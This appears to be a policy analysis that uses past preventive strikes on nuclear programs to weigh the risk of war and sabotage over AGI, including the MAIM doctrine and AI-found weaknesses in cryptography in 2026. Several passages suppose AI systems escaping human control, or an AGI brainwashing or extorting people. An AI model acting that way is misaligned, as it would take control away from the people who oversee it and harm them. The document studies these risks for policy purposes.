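Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was monitoring it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed.

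The air raid was a complete success, but Braut-Hegghammer (2011), drawing on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that it set off a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. Until then, Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting, and political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of her evidence in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and she argues that its purpose was to give Iraqi scientists know-how they would need if Iraq later acquired a better reactor free of inspection.

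The strike did push Iraq's scientists onto a harder and slower technical route, and the secret program was grossly inefficient. But Iraq was on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the work. So the raid probably delayed one path to a bomb while making Saddam far more determined to find another.

The Iraqi sources are strong evidence against Begin's justification for the raid, which was that Iraq already had a bomb program under way. A defender of the raid could still argue that a dictator who was collecting nuclear know-how might have started a weapons program anyway, and the sources can't rule this out.

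Braut-Hegghammer suspects that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state that has only begun its program may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it, but one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and the strike gives it a reason to want a deterrent. In 2011 she gave Iran as an example of a state that had mastered the technology.

### Iran, 2025

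On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on June 22 American aircraft struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Fuhrmann had argued in 2012 that Iran's many sites made an attack much less likely to succeed there than in Iraq or Syria. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, but Iran had also become a weaker opponent. Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses in 2024 and badly hurt Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally Iran relied on to retaliate.

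The extent of the delay was disputed from the start. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a setback of a few months in a leaked early assessment, and the Pentagon later spoke of up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The Belfer Center brief had warned that strikes can drive a program out of sight while giving outsiders a false sense of security.

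About eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, so the first strikes had evidently not resolved the conflict. The second war also makes the first strikes' long-term effect almost impossible to measure, since nobody can now observe what Iran would have rebuilt without a second attack. Braut-Hegghammer's prediction that an attack would speed Iran toward a bomb therefore remains unproven.

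### What the attackers had in common

Karl Mueller, cited earlier on AGI and deterrence, led an older study of such decisions, RAND's *Striking First* (2006). It reduces the choice to two variables: how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack, and how much better off a state would be if it struck first. Leaders rarely judge both to be high. The nuclear cases fit this scheme and suggest three more specific conditions that made leaders act.

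One was a belief that time was running out, though the weapon itself didn't have to be close. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was on the verge of building a bomb, but Israel was about to lose its chance to stop them easily, before the reactors were working. In 1964 China was weeks away from having a bomb, and the United States did not attack.

AI development has no milestone as clear as the start-up of a reactor, so a government has no obvious deadline for an attack. That is reassuring, but a worried leader could treat almost any reported advance as the last chance to act, and would have poor means of checking it. American analysts misjudged China's bomb program even though they had spy planes and satellites and knew what an enrichment plant was for. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which *Striking First* classes as a preventive attack, is a worse case, because the invaders found no substantial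 nuclear weapons program.

The attackers also chose weak targets. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would cripple the program, and neither could match Israel in the air. *Unfair Fights* extends the bargaining model of war and concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is large. It also concludes that rising states approaching parity are not a particular problem, although scholars have long thought them especially dangerous. On this reasoning, two countries as strong as the United States and China should be less prone to preventive war than Israel and Iraq were.

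The third condition was that retaliation looked bearable. Iraq was already fighting Iran when Israel bombed Osirak. This condition was not met in the Chinese case or in South Asia. In 1984, Pakistani officials considered attacking India's nuclear installations while Indira Gandhi was again considering an attack on theirs. Each side had something valuable that the other could reach, and in 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The United States and China are in a similar position, since each has expensive AI infrastructure that the other could attack, but their nuclear arsenals are much larger.

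The three statistical predictors are less comforting. All three apply to China as a potential American target: American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, China is highly autocratic, and the two governments' interests clash. The United States, as a potential Chinese target, is a democracy, and no democracy without nuclear weapons had its nuclear program attacked. Read literally, that pattern makes Washington the likelier attacker, but it is weak evidence of how an autocracy would treat a powerful democratic rival. Most of the democracies that sought the bomb were American allies or had no enemy able to stop them, and in 1967 Egypt, an autocracy, had plans to bomb democratic Israel's main nuclear facility.

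### How far the comparison holds

Uranium enrichment depends on a few large, specialized plants, and bombing one destroys material that took years to make. AI research is spread over many companies and data centers. Developers can copy a trained model to another building or country, and researchers take their methods with them. An attack could destroy a great deal of computing power without destroying the models already trained on it. This makes a single decisive strike, like the one on Osirak, less plausible against AI. These obstacles matter less if the attacker only wants to delay a training run that needs one very large site.

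Commercial use protects AI data centers less than it may seem to. A government that wants to look restrained has reason to avoid attacking a data center that serves banks and hospitals, and its own citizens may be among the customers. But Israel bombed Osirak, which was officially a civilian reactor under inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr. Iran also attacked data centers in the Gulf during the 2026 war. Israel did not trust the inspectors at Osirak because it did not trust Saddam. Even if AI companies opened their data centers to foreign inspectors, a sufficiently hostile government might not trust the inspections either.

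Nuclear weapons are the largest difference. States have occasionally considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a country that already had the bomb. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow threatened China's nuclear program during their border fighting in 1969, although Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was serious. Fuhrmann's survey has just one example of a state carrying out such an attack. In 1991, Iraq, already under heavy bombing by an American-led coalition, fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona facility and missed.

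Mueller and his coauthors thought that a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state would normally have to destroy all of its nuclear weapons. An attack on data centers wouldn't have to, but the attacker would be betting that the victim would not use those weapons in retaliation. That is a better bet than trying to disarm China or the United States, but no government has ever made a similar one.

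The nuclear record may understate the danger in one respect. By 1963 the world had lived with atomic bombs for eighteen years, and Robert Johnson could draw on that experience to argue that a few Chinese weapons would not overturn the balance of power. No one has comparable experience of AGI, so an official trying to calm a frightened president today would have much less evidence to cite.

### Restraint leaves fewer records

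Decisions not to bomb a reactor are harder to detect than bombings because the only evidence is in documents, many of them secret. Historians did not document Kennedy's interest in attacking China until 1988, a quarter of a century later. That same year McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but the declassified documents contradict this description. Robert Johnson's full study of the military options was still classified in 2000.

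Even the published documents have gaps. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded a June 1963 White House meeting in his diary. The version of his entry in the government's official history omits the passage about an "accidental drop", according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

Secrecy makes it hard to estimate from the historical record how likely such attacks are. If governments have often considered an attack, decided against it and kept the records secret, then the known cases overstate how often such deliberations lead to an attack. Secret sabotage biases the estimate in the other direction, since some attacks never become public. And because American archives are more open than Russian or Chinese ones, historians know far more about why the United States held back than about what would restrain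 China. If either government has already considered a strike on the other's AI program and rejected it, the public may not find out for decades.

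## Would the first state with AGI really be able to dominate a nuclear rival?

Analysts have no experience of AGI, but they can still ask what a state with AGI would need to do to dominate an enemy that can already destroy its cities, and to what extent greater intelligence would help.

### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for dominance in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research soon after reaching human level, then compress years of progress into months. He thought a one- or two-year lead in superintelligence could make a war as lopsided as the 1991 Gulf War, even against a nuclear power. In that war, an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. Against a nuclear power, he argued, better sensors would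 find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable weapons, and missile defenses would stop most of what was left.

A short lead could matter this much because an intelligence explosion would widen it. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and AI speeds up research tenfold once a laboratory reaches a certain level. By the time the second laboratory reaches that level, the first has made five years' worth of ordinary progress. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, describes how a state could use such a lead to interfere with its rivals' AI work and build an economic, then industrial, then military advantage, until it held "a position of unrivaled dominance". He adds that a rival that stayed almost level throughout would probably keep its power, since the size of the gap matters more than who crosses a threshold first.

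In 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five hard problems that AGI could create for national security:

1. Decisive "wonder weapons" emerge suddenly and give the first state to have them a significant advantage.
2. A systemic shift changes the global balance of power.
3. People without expertise become able to develop weapons of mass destruction.
4. Artificial entities with their own agency threaten global security.
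5. Strategic instability increases.

Only wonder weapons and a shift in power would make AGI decisive for the state that owns it. The weapons would arrive suddenly, while the shift could take years of faster growth. Mitre and Predd forecast neither in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They accept AGI as a "technically credible possibility" with uncertain timing and implications, and think it would be reckless for the United States to assume otherwise.

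### What a first strike would have to get right

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war was discussed earlier, considers wonder weapons and a power shift too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or an attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he begins by noting that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To undo that advantage, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that eliminates the enemy's arsenal or a nearly perfect defense.

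A first strike would have to disable or destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose the target has 300 warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is about 5%, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9% per warhead, the chance that at least one survives is about one in four.

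The attacker also could not know beforehand whether the 99.9% figure was right. A disarming strike happens once, whereas engineers can refine an air traffic system over millions of flights. No government can rehearse the strike against the real target, so a president would have to risk several cities on an unproven estimate. AGI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions that no one had been able to test. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether its forecasts were better than existing ones or badly misleading.

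The attacker's odds improve if a single failure can disable many weapons at once. A cyberattack on the command system might do this, because a missile crew that never receives an order won't fire. But Fearon argues that such a blackout would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy restored contact.

Even without AGI, defenders can also make the attacker's job harder. They can *air-gap* their command systems (physically separate them from outside networks) and hide weapons among decoys. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon draws on, that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from many sensors into a reliable picture of a well-hidden arsenal. If new sensors made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their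 missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. And if a general chooses between plans by flipping coins in private, no machine can work out the choice before the order goes out.

Missile defense faces similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys give a defender more objects to track. A nearly perfect defense would also push rivals toward weapons that bypass it. Russia's worries about American missile defenses seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

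Most of these countermeasures take time, so the best argument for dominance is that a rival might not be able to rearrange its forces fast enough if AI compressed a decade of research into a year. But the attacker would also need time to build the sensor networks and drone fleets that are supposed to defeat large nuclear arsenals, which already exist and are partly hidden. A research speedup that large would therefore threaten a nuclear rival only if factories sped up almost as much, or if the attack needed little more than software. Delaney thinks one of the more exotic proposals, using miniature drones to temporarily block missile launchers, could still leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

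### If AGI can do anything

A believer can always reply that a superintelligence would think of something else. Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could hack into nuclear command systems, defenders would air-gap them. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could then brainwash or extort the people inside, though he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

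He objects that nobody can assess a policy if analysts may assume any capability that physics permits, because every policy then fails against some imagined threat. The only rational course would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power.

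Fearon argues that AGI could not predict events that depend on countless invisible interactions, such as whether a war between the United States and China in 2028 would turn nuclear. It also could not remove the need for thousands of people and organizations to agree on how to build and use a new weapon.

This is a sensible way to conduct the debate, but it can't rule out a wonder weapon. A strategist in 1900 who tried to list the weapons of 1950 would probably have missed the atomic bomb. Governments can still use this approach as a test by asking officials who want to attack a rival over AGI to name the capability they fear and explain why the obvious countermeasures would fail.

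### Safe from invasion, but still a great power?

Even if AGI produced no wonder weapon, it might make a country so rich that its rivals could not keep up. Fearon offers North Korea as a counterexample. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and 2% of China's, and its economy is minuscule. Yet the United States, which has thousands more nuclear warheads, cannot safely invade it and has had no noticeable success in coercing it to stop developing nuclear weapons. In his view, an economic boom driven by AGI would not change this.

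Fearon compares great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares confrontations between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. In the earlier model, AGI cut a state's chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.05, so the state could demand almost nothing in a bargain. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could still demand much more, at least on matters it considers vital.

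North Korea's security may not reassure a leader in Beijing much, though. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has fallen or China is no longer a great power. A secure arsenal makes it very hard for foreigners to overthrow the party by force, but China could keep all its missiles and still lose its rank as a great power. Its leaders would still face the prospect of years of bad bargains, which drives the commitment problem.

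Fearon also accepts that AGI could help a state take territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital. He mentions China trying to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His argument is therefore much stronger against the fear of invasion than the fear of decline.

He expects AGI's worst effects on security to come instead from individuals and small groups, whom it could help to make biological or chemical weapons and to run propaganda campaigns that destroy trust within a society. The United States and China might share an interest in preventing the spread of such weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did with nuclear weapons.

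### Why a perfect planner would still lose battles

AGI could make more of a difference in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, or in limited wars between countries that have them. Weisiger expects it to bring real advantages there, but smaller ones than many people imagine, because of how wars work.

Intelligent enemies avoid being predictable. If someone hides a coin in one hand at random, even a genius will guess wrong half the time. Commanders vary their strategies for the same reason, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of its contests. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If the Allies had realized this sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German forces advancing through the Ardennes. An AGI might have identified Germany's plan as the best available, but the plan could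 still have failed.

An attacker with a perfect plan would also have to get through the enemy's defenses. Modern armies disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time, because firepower destroys forces that mass in one place. AGI might find the route with the fewest losses, but Weisiger thinks taking it would be "far from free". Fearon even guesses that AGI would favor the defender once both sides had it, since attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground.

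An army that relied on AGI would constantly have to replace losses of its most important equipment, so it could fight only as fast as its factories could supply it. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting, and each new weapon quickly becomes a target. Weisiger adds that many of the benefits of machine speed would be available well before AGI. An advanced army with good but lesser AI would therefore not be helpless.

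Military victory might not bring political control either. The United States had more than enough firepower in Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that propaganda written by AGI would solve this problem. If people came to suspect that every friendly message came from a machine, they might become more nationalistic.

The argument about production is open to dispute, because people who expect explosive growth expect AGI to design and run the factories too, which would loosen the limit Weisiger describes. Fearon thinks this could be AGI's most important military effect, though he thinks success would depend more on a country's society and government than on AGI itself. History better supports the argument about political control, but that argument may not reassure a leader who expects to lose the war, since Iraq's resistance to American plans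 after 2003 did not help Saddam Hussein.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, but still cautions that a state would have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. AGI would need to perform particular valuable tasks more cost-effectively than other methods. This conversion might sometimes prove unworkable, and AGI could even reduce a state's power, for instance if its government lost control of the system.

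### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Most of this debate concerns AI systems that nobody has built. In 2026, however, AI began to find flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A method for breaking an enemy's codes would come closer to a software-only attack than most hypothetical superweapons would.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, Anthropic researchers used a model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither of these early results affected any system in use.

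On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American government networks to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, which should resist quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

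Officials chose their words carefully. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, contrasts the NSA's phrase "significant threat" with a statement by three agencies that the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat". None of the agencies said that anyone had broken current encryption. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods. Tsai (2026) reproduces his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

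The *New York Times* has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). By that account, Anthropic knew of it by October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

People who believe AGI would be decisive can find support in this discovery. It was sudden and private, and a government that kept such a secret might be able to read a rival's messages for some time. Repairs also take much longer than discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June executive order requires American agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures. In separate research, Anthropic had just found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards.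 The attack poses no practical danger, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run.

Other details favor the skeptics. Two companies found the weakness within a short time of each other, so neither was the only one to know about it for long. Replacement standards already existed, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Weisiger had considered cyber operations the field where AI was most likely to far outperform people, but still doubted that it could leave an enemy defenseless there.

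The discoveries bear on nuclear command because it relies on radio links, which can't be air-gapped. American commanders reach their nuclear forces over many frequency bands, with relays on aircraft and satellites, according to CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*. Frequency hopping and strong cryptography help protect the messages. The Department of War's *Securing Global Dominance* announces a Pentagon plan for post-quantum cryptography that also covers command and control systems.

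Nobody has said publicly that nuclear links use the weakened algorithms. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA's removal list contains no methods that the agency approves for national security systems. This is only modestly reassuring, because the list may not match the undisclosed flaws.

If a nuclear command link depended on a weakened cryptographic algorithm, an enemy who could read its messages would learn a great deal, but reading them would not let the enemy stop a launch. Forging or blocking orders would be more dangerous, though the enemy would also have to defeat the other channels, and the weapons would still exist.

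Fearon wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make these links impenetrable, and suggested combining high-level encryption with printed tables of random codes. The events of 2026 are a reason to trust the encryption a little less, but they don't affect the tables, because random codes shared in advance contain no mathematical pattern for an AI to discover.

### What leaders believe

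A Chinese official could reasonably read the December announcement differently. American companies found the flaws, told Washington, and consulted it about what to reveal and when. The official might wonder what else their unreleased models have found, and whether any of it concerns Chinese missiles. Washington could truthfully answer that it has no way to disarm China, but it would give the same answer if it had one.

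Good spies would only partly solve this problem. Delaney argues that tracking a rival's progress is far easier than predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology. Beijing could know exactly how capable an American model was and still misjudge what an army could do with it. Although Delaney regards nuclear deterrence as a serious obstacle to dominance, he thinks Chinese leaders would probably expect to lose nearly all their power if only the United States had superintelligence. MAIM's advocates base their doctrine of sabotage on a similar expectation.

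Some beliefs about AGI would not encourage an attack. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, and then to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They would then have little reason to sabotage the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

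Mueller's warning about leaders' beliefs applies even if Fearon is right. A government that wrongly fears a disarming strike has the same motive to attack as one whose fear is justified. It might never discover its mistake, because a successful attack would stop the rival's program before it could show that the fear was unfounded.

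## How did the expectation of superintelligence produce a doctrine of sabotage?

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a national strategy built around the fear of a rival's superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The paper predicted that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. It called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

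In *TIME* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center from the air. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, opens with that proposal. Yudkowsky feared that AI would escape human control, whoever built it. Hendrycks and his coauthors kept that fear and added a second, that a rival might build superintelligence and stay in control of it.

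### Why a rival would not stand by

A state that races to superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control, which would give the state what Hendrycks and colleagues call a *strategic monopoly*, enough power to decide the fate of every other country. They write that such a state "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Because both outcomes threaten other countries' survival, their governments will try to disable the project rather than wait to see how it turns out.

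Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even allies would have reason to worry about a project that might escape its makers' control. That possibility also makes it harder to reassure rivals. Beijing would have trouble believing an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, because of the commitment problem, and even a believable promise would not reduce the risk of an accident.

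The doctrine is meant above all to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves instead of helping human researchers. It could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for such a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This expresses the belief that a lead in AI could be decisive, and because the statement is public, Chinese intelligence officers can read it too.

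The doctrine began partly as an argument against the United States racing to build AGI. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Hendrycks and his coauthors replied that rivals would sabotage it. Its data centers would be easy to find, many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and protecting its secrets from a superpower would badly slow the project.

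### The ladder, and how to keep it steady

"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible responses as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then open cyberattacks. Above those are physical attacks on data centers, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. At the top are wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. A ladder gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

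Left alone, this could easily get out of hand, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose four safeguards:

- Governments tell each other in advance which AI projects would provoke which response.
- Companies build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- States open their data centers to some form of inspection, so that nobody attacks one that merely serves ordinary customers. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies.
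- Neither side hardens its AI projects so heavily that the other could no longer disrupt them.

On the last point, they want laboratories to be safe from terrorists and disloyal employees, but regard security against a superpower as extremely difficult and much less important. A country would therefore have to leave its most valuable new industry vulnerable to an enemy. The precedent is nuclear deterrence, in which each superpower's cities were exposed to the other's missiles. Many strategists credit that exposure with keeping the peace.

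### Prediction or proposal?

The three authors describe MAIM as a standoff the world is already approaching, as well as recommending it. They argue that states have both the motive and the means for sabotage, and that the safeguards would only stabilize the standoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default. It cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The North Korean case most closely resembles a clash between the United States and China, because North Korea had already tested a bomb.

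Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they couldn't tell whether the paper was predicting how states will behave or recommending how they should. A defender of the paper, replying below their article, conceded that it could have been clearer. He explained that deterrence is possible because frontier AI needs vast concentrations of computing power, which states can watch and cripple. The paper's recommendation is to keep projects vulnerable even if technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

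By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were describing the starting point as a "default regime of unstructured preemption", which their safeguards would turn into stable deterrence. This is narrower than saying that MAIM already exists, and more worrying, because the motive to attack comes with the technology but governments would have to build the deterrence.

Even the narrower claim is hard to confirm. Abecassis, at MIRI, asks why, apart from export controls, states aren't visibly threatening or sabotaging one another to stop AI progress today. Some sabotage may be secret, but the simpler explanation is that governments don't yet hold the two beliefs strongly enough. If so, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts how governments would act if they shared its view of AI.

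### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with MAD, but the two threats work differently at every step:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's cities | To disrupt the rival's AI project, and possibly much more |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| On what evidence | Incoming missiles or actual explosions | An estimate of how far the rival's AI has advanced and what it is for |
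| What happens afterwards | Both countries lie in ruins | The victim still has its engineers, its army and its nuclear weapons |

The second row matters most. A nuclear power can be patient because its submarines would survive an attack and could answer it later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold, the value a leader would have to place on a successful first strike before attempting one:

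**V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π**

π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from making the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worth attempting for a prize of about 12. If the chance falls to 10%, the prize has to be worth 910. Hard-to-find submarines lower the chance of success so much that the prize needed to justify a strike is too large to be realistic, so a government that waits can expect to survive.

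The paper assumes that waiting is dangerous in a race to AGI. If one state gets there first and keeps control of its AGI, it dominates so completely that its rivals cannot retaliate. If it loses control, its rivals are ruined too. On these assumptions, a state has to make its threat before the race is over, and sabotage is the obvious choice. MAIM thus substitutes the threat of sabotage for the threat of retaliation that superintelligence would supposedly take away. If James Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals would survive a rival's AGI, states could still retaliate, and governments can be much more patient than the doctrine suggests.

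RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first official policy. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation dependable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them (a clear trigger, visible attacks, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules) and that the other three are uncertain.

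Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. The mere risk that somebody will wreck an expensive project can discourage a government from starting it. This is true, but it fits badly with their idea that early sabotage sends a message. If a training run fails for no apparent reason, the victim can't tell which government objects, or to what, so a saboteur who wants to send a message has to give up the anonymity that made sabotage look safe.

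They also call MAIM "preemption". By the definitions used here it is prevention, because the target is building a technology, not preparing an attack. They defend the word by widening the idea of aggression, so that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war and a threat to disrupt it is self-defense. When Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller called such threats "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description fitted the bid for dominance better. A government that accepts this argument has removed one of the ordinary restraints on preventive war, which is that everyone regards whoever shoots first as the aggressor.

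### Could anyone see well enough to act?

A state can deter a rival from building superintelligence only if it can detect the attempt. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new design that makes them far more productive.

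When real bids for dominance through AI are rare, even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 AI projects look suspicious from abroad, 50 of them are real bids, and analysts judge each project correctly 90% of the time. The analysts will raise the alarm over 45 of the real bids and 95 of the 950 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

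Arnold offers DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that states may have poor intelligence about their rivals' AI progress. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because the company had done so much with relatively little hardware. R1 was no military threat, and a fleet of machines automating AI research might be easier to notice. Still, the case shows that a laboratory can advance quickly without much visible change in its computing power, chips or data centers, the usual things to watch.

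A leader who believes superintelligence would be decisive will lean toward attacking, because the permanent subjugation that could follow a rival's breakthrough is more frightening than the war that a needless attack could start. Arnold thinks each side could also decide to strike first for fear that its own apparent progress toward superintelligence will provoke an attack.

Better spying would reduce the errors, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it. Arnold sees this as a source of tension, though theft might sometimes reduce tension instead. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counted stealing a trained model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A Chinese government that had a copy of the best American model would have less reason to bomb the data center that produced it.

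Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments would guess, and some would guess wrong. The safeguards would at least leave them less to guess about, by providing inspections and ways to verify where chips are. They also say that intelligence agencies don't need a new doctrine to spy on AI laboratories or prepare cyberattacks on them, because this is already their job.

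Inspections would be hard to get. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of an attack will give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's Abecassis calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but can get them only by threatening to attack over a crossing it cannot yet detect. It might instead have to threaten AI projects that aren't dangerous, or targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and let negotiated inspection develop later. This may be the only realistic order, but it would make the doctrine least reliable in its early years.

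### Where is the line?

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and none of them will look like the moment to start a war. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller warned that each side would then watch the other with something close to paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation entirely on their own. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react, which leaves almost no room for error. Abecassis also argues that companies could approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack, a technique strategists call salami slicing. Developers can't stay short of the line just by avoiding research on automation, because a model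 that gets better at programming in general will probably get better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for others to intervene, and that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without ever saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Similarly, courts enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable". They admit that a line can be too vague and give "AGI" as an example, because a state that threatened sabotage if its rival reached "AGI" would not tell the rival anything it could use.

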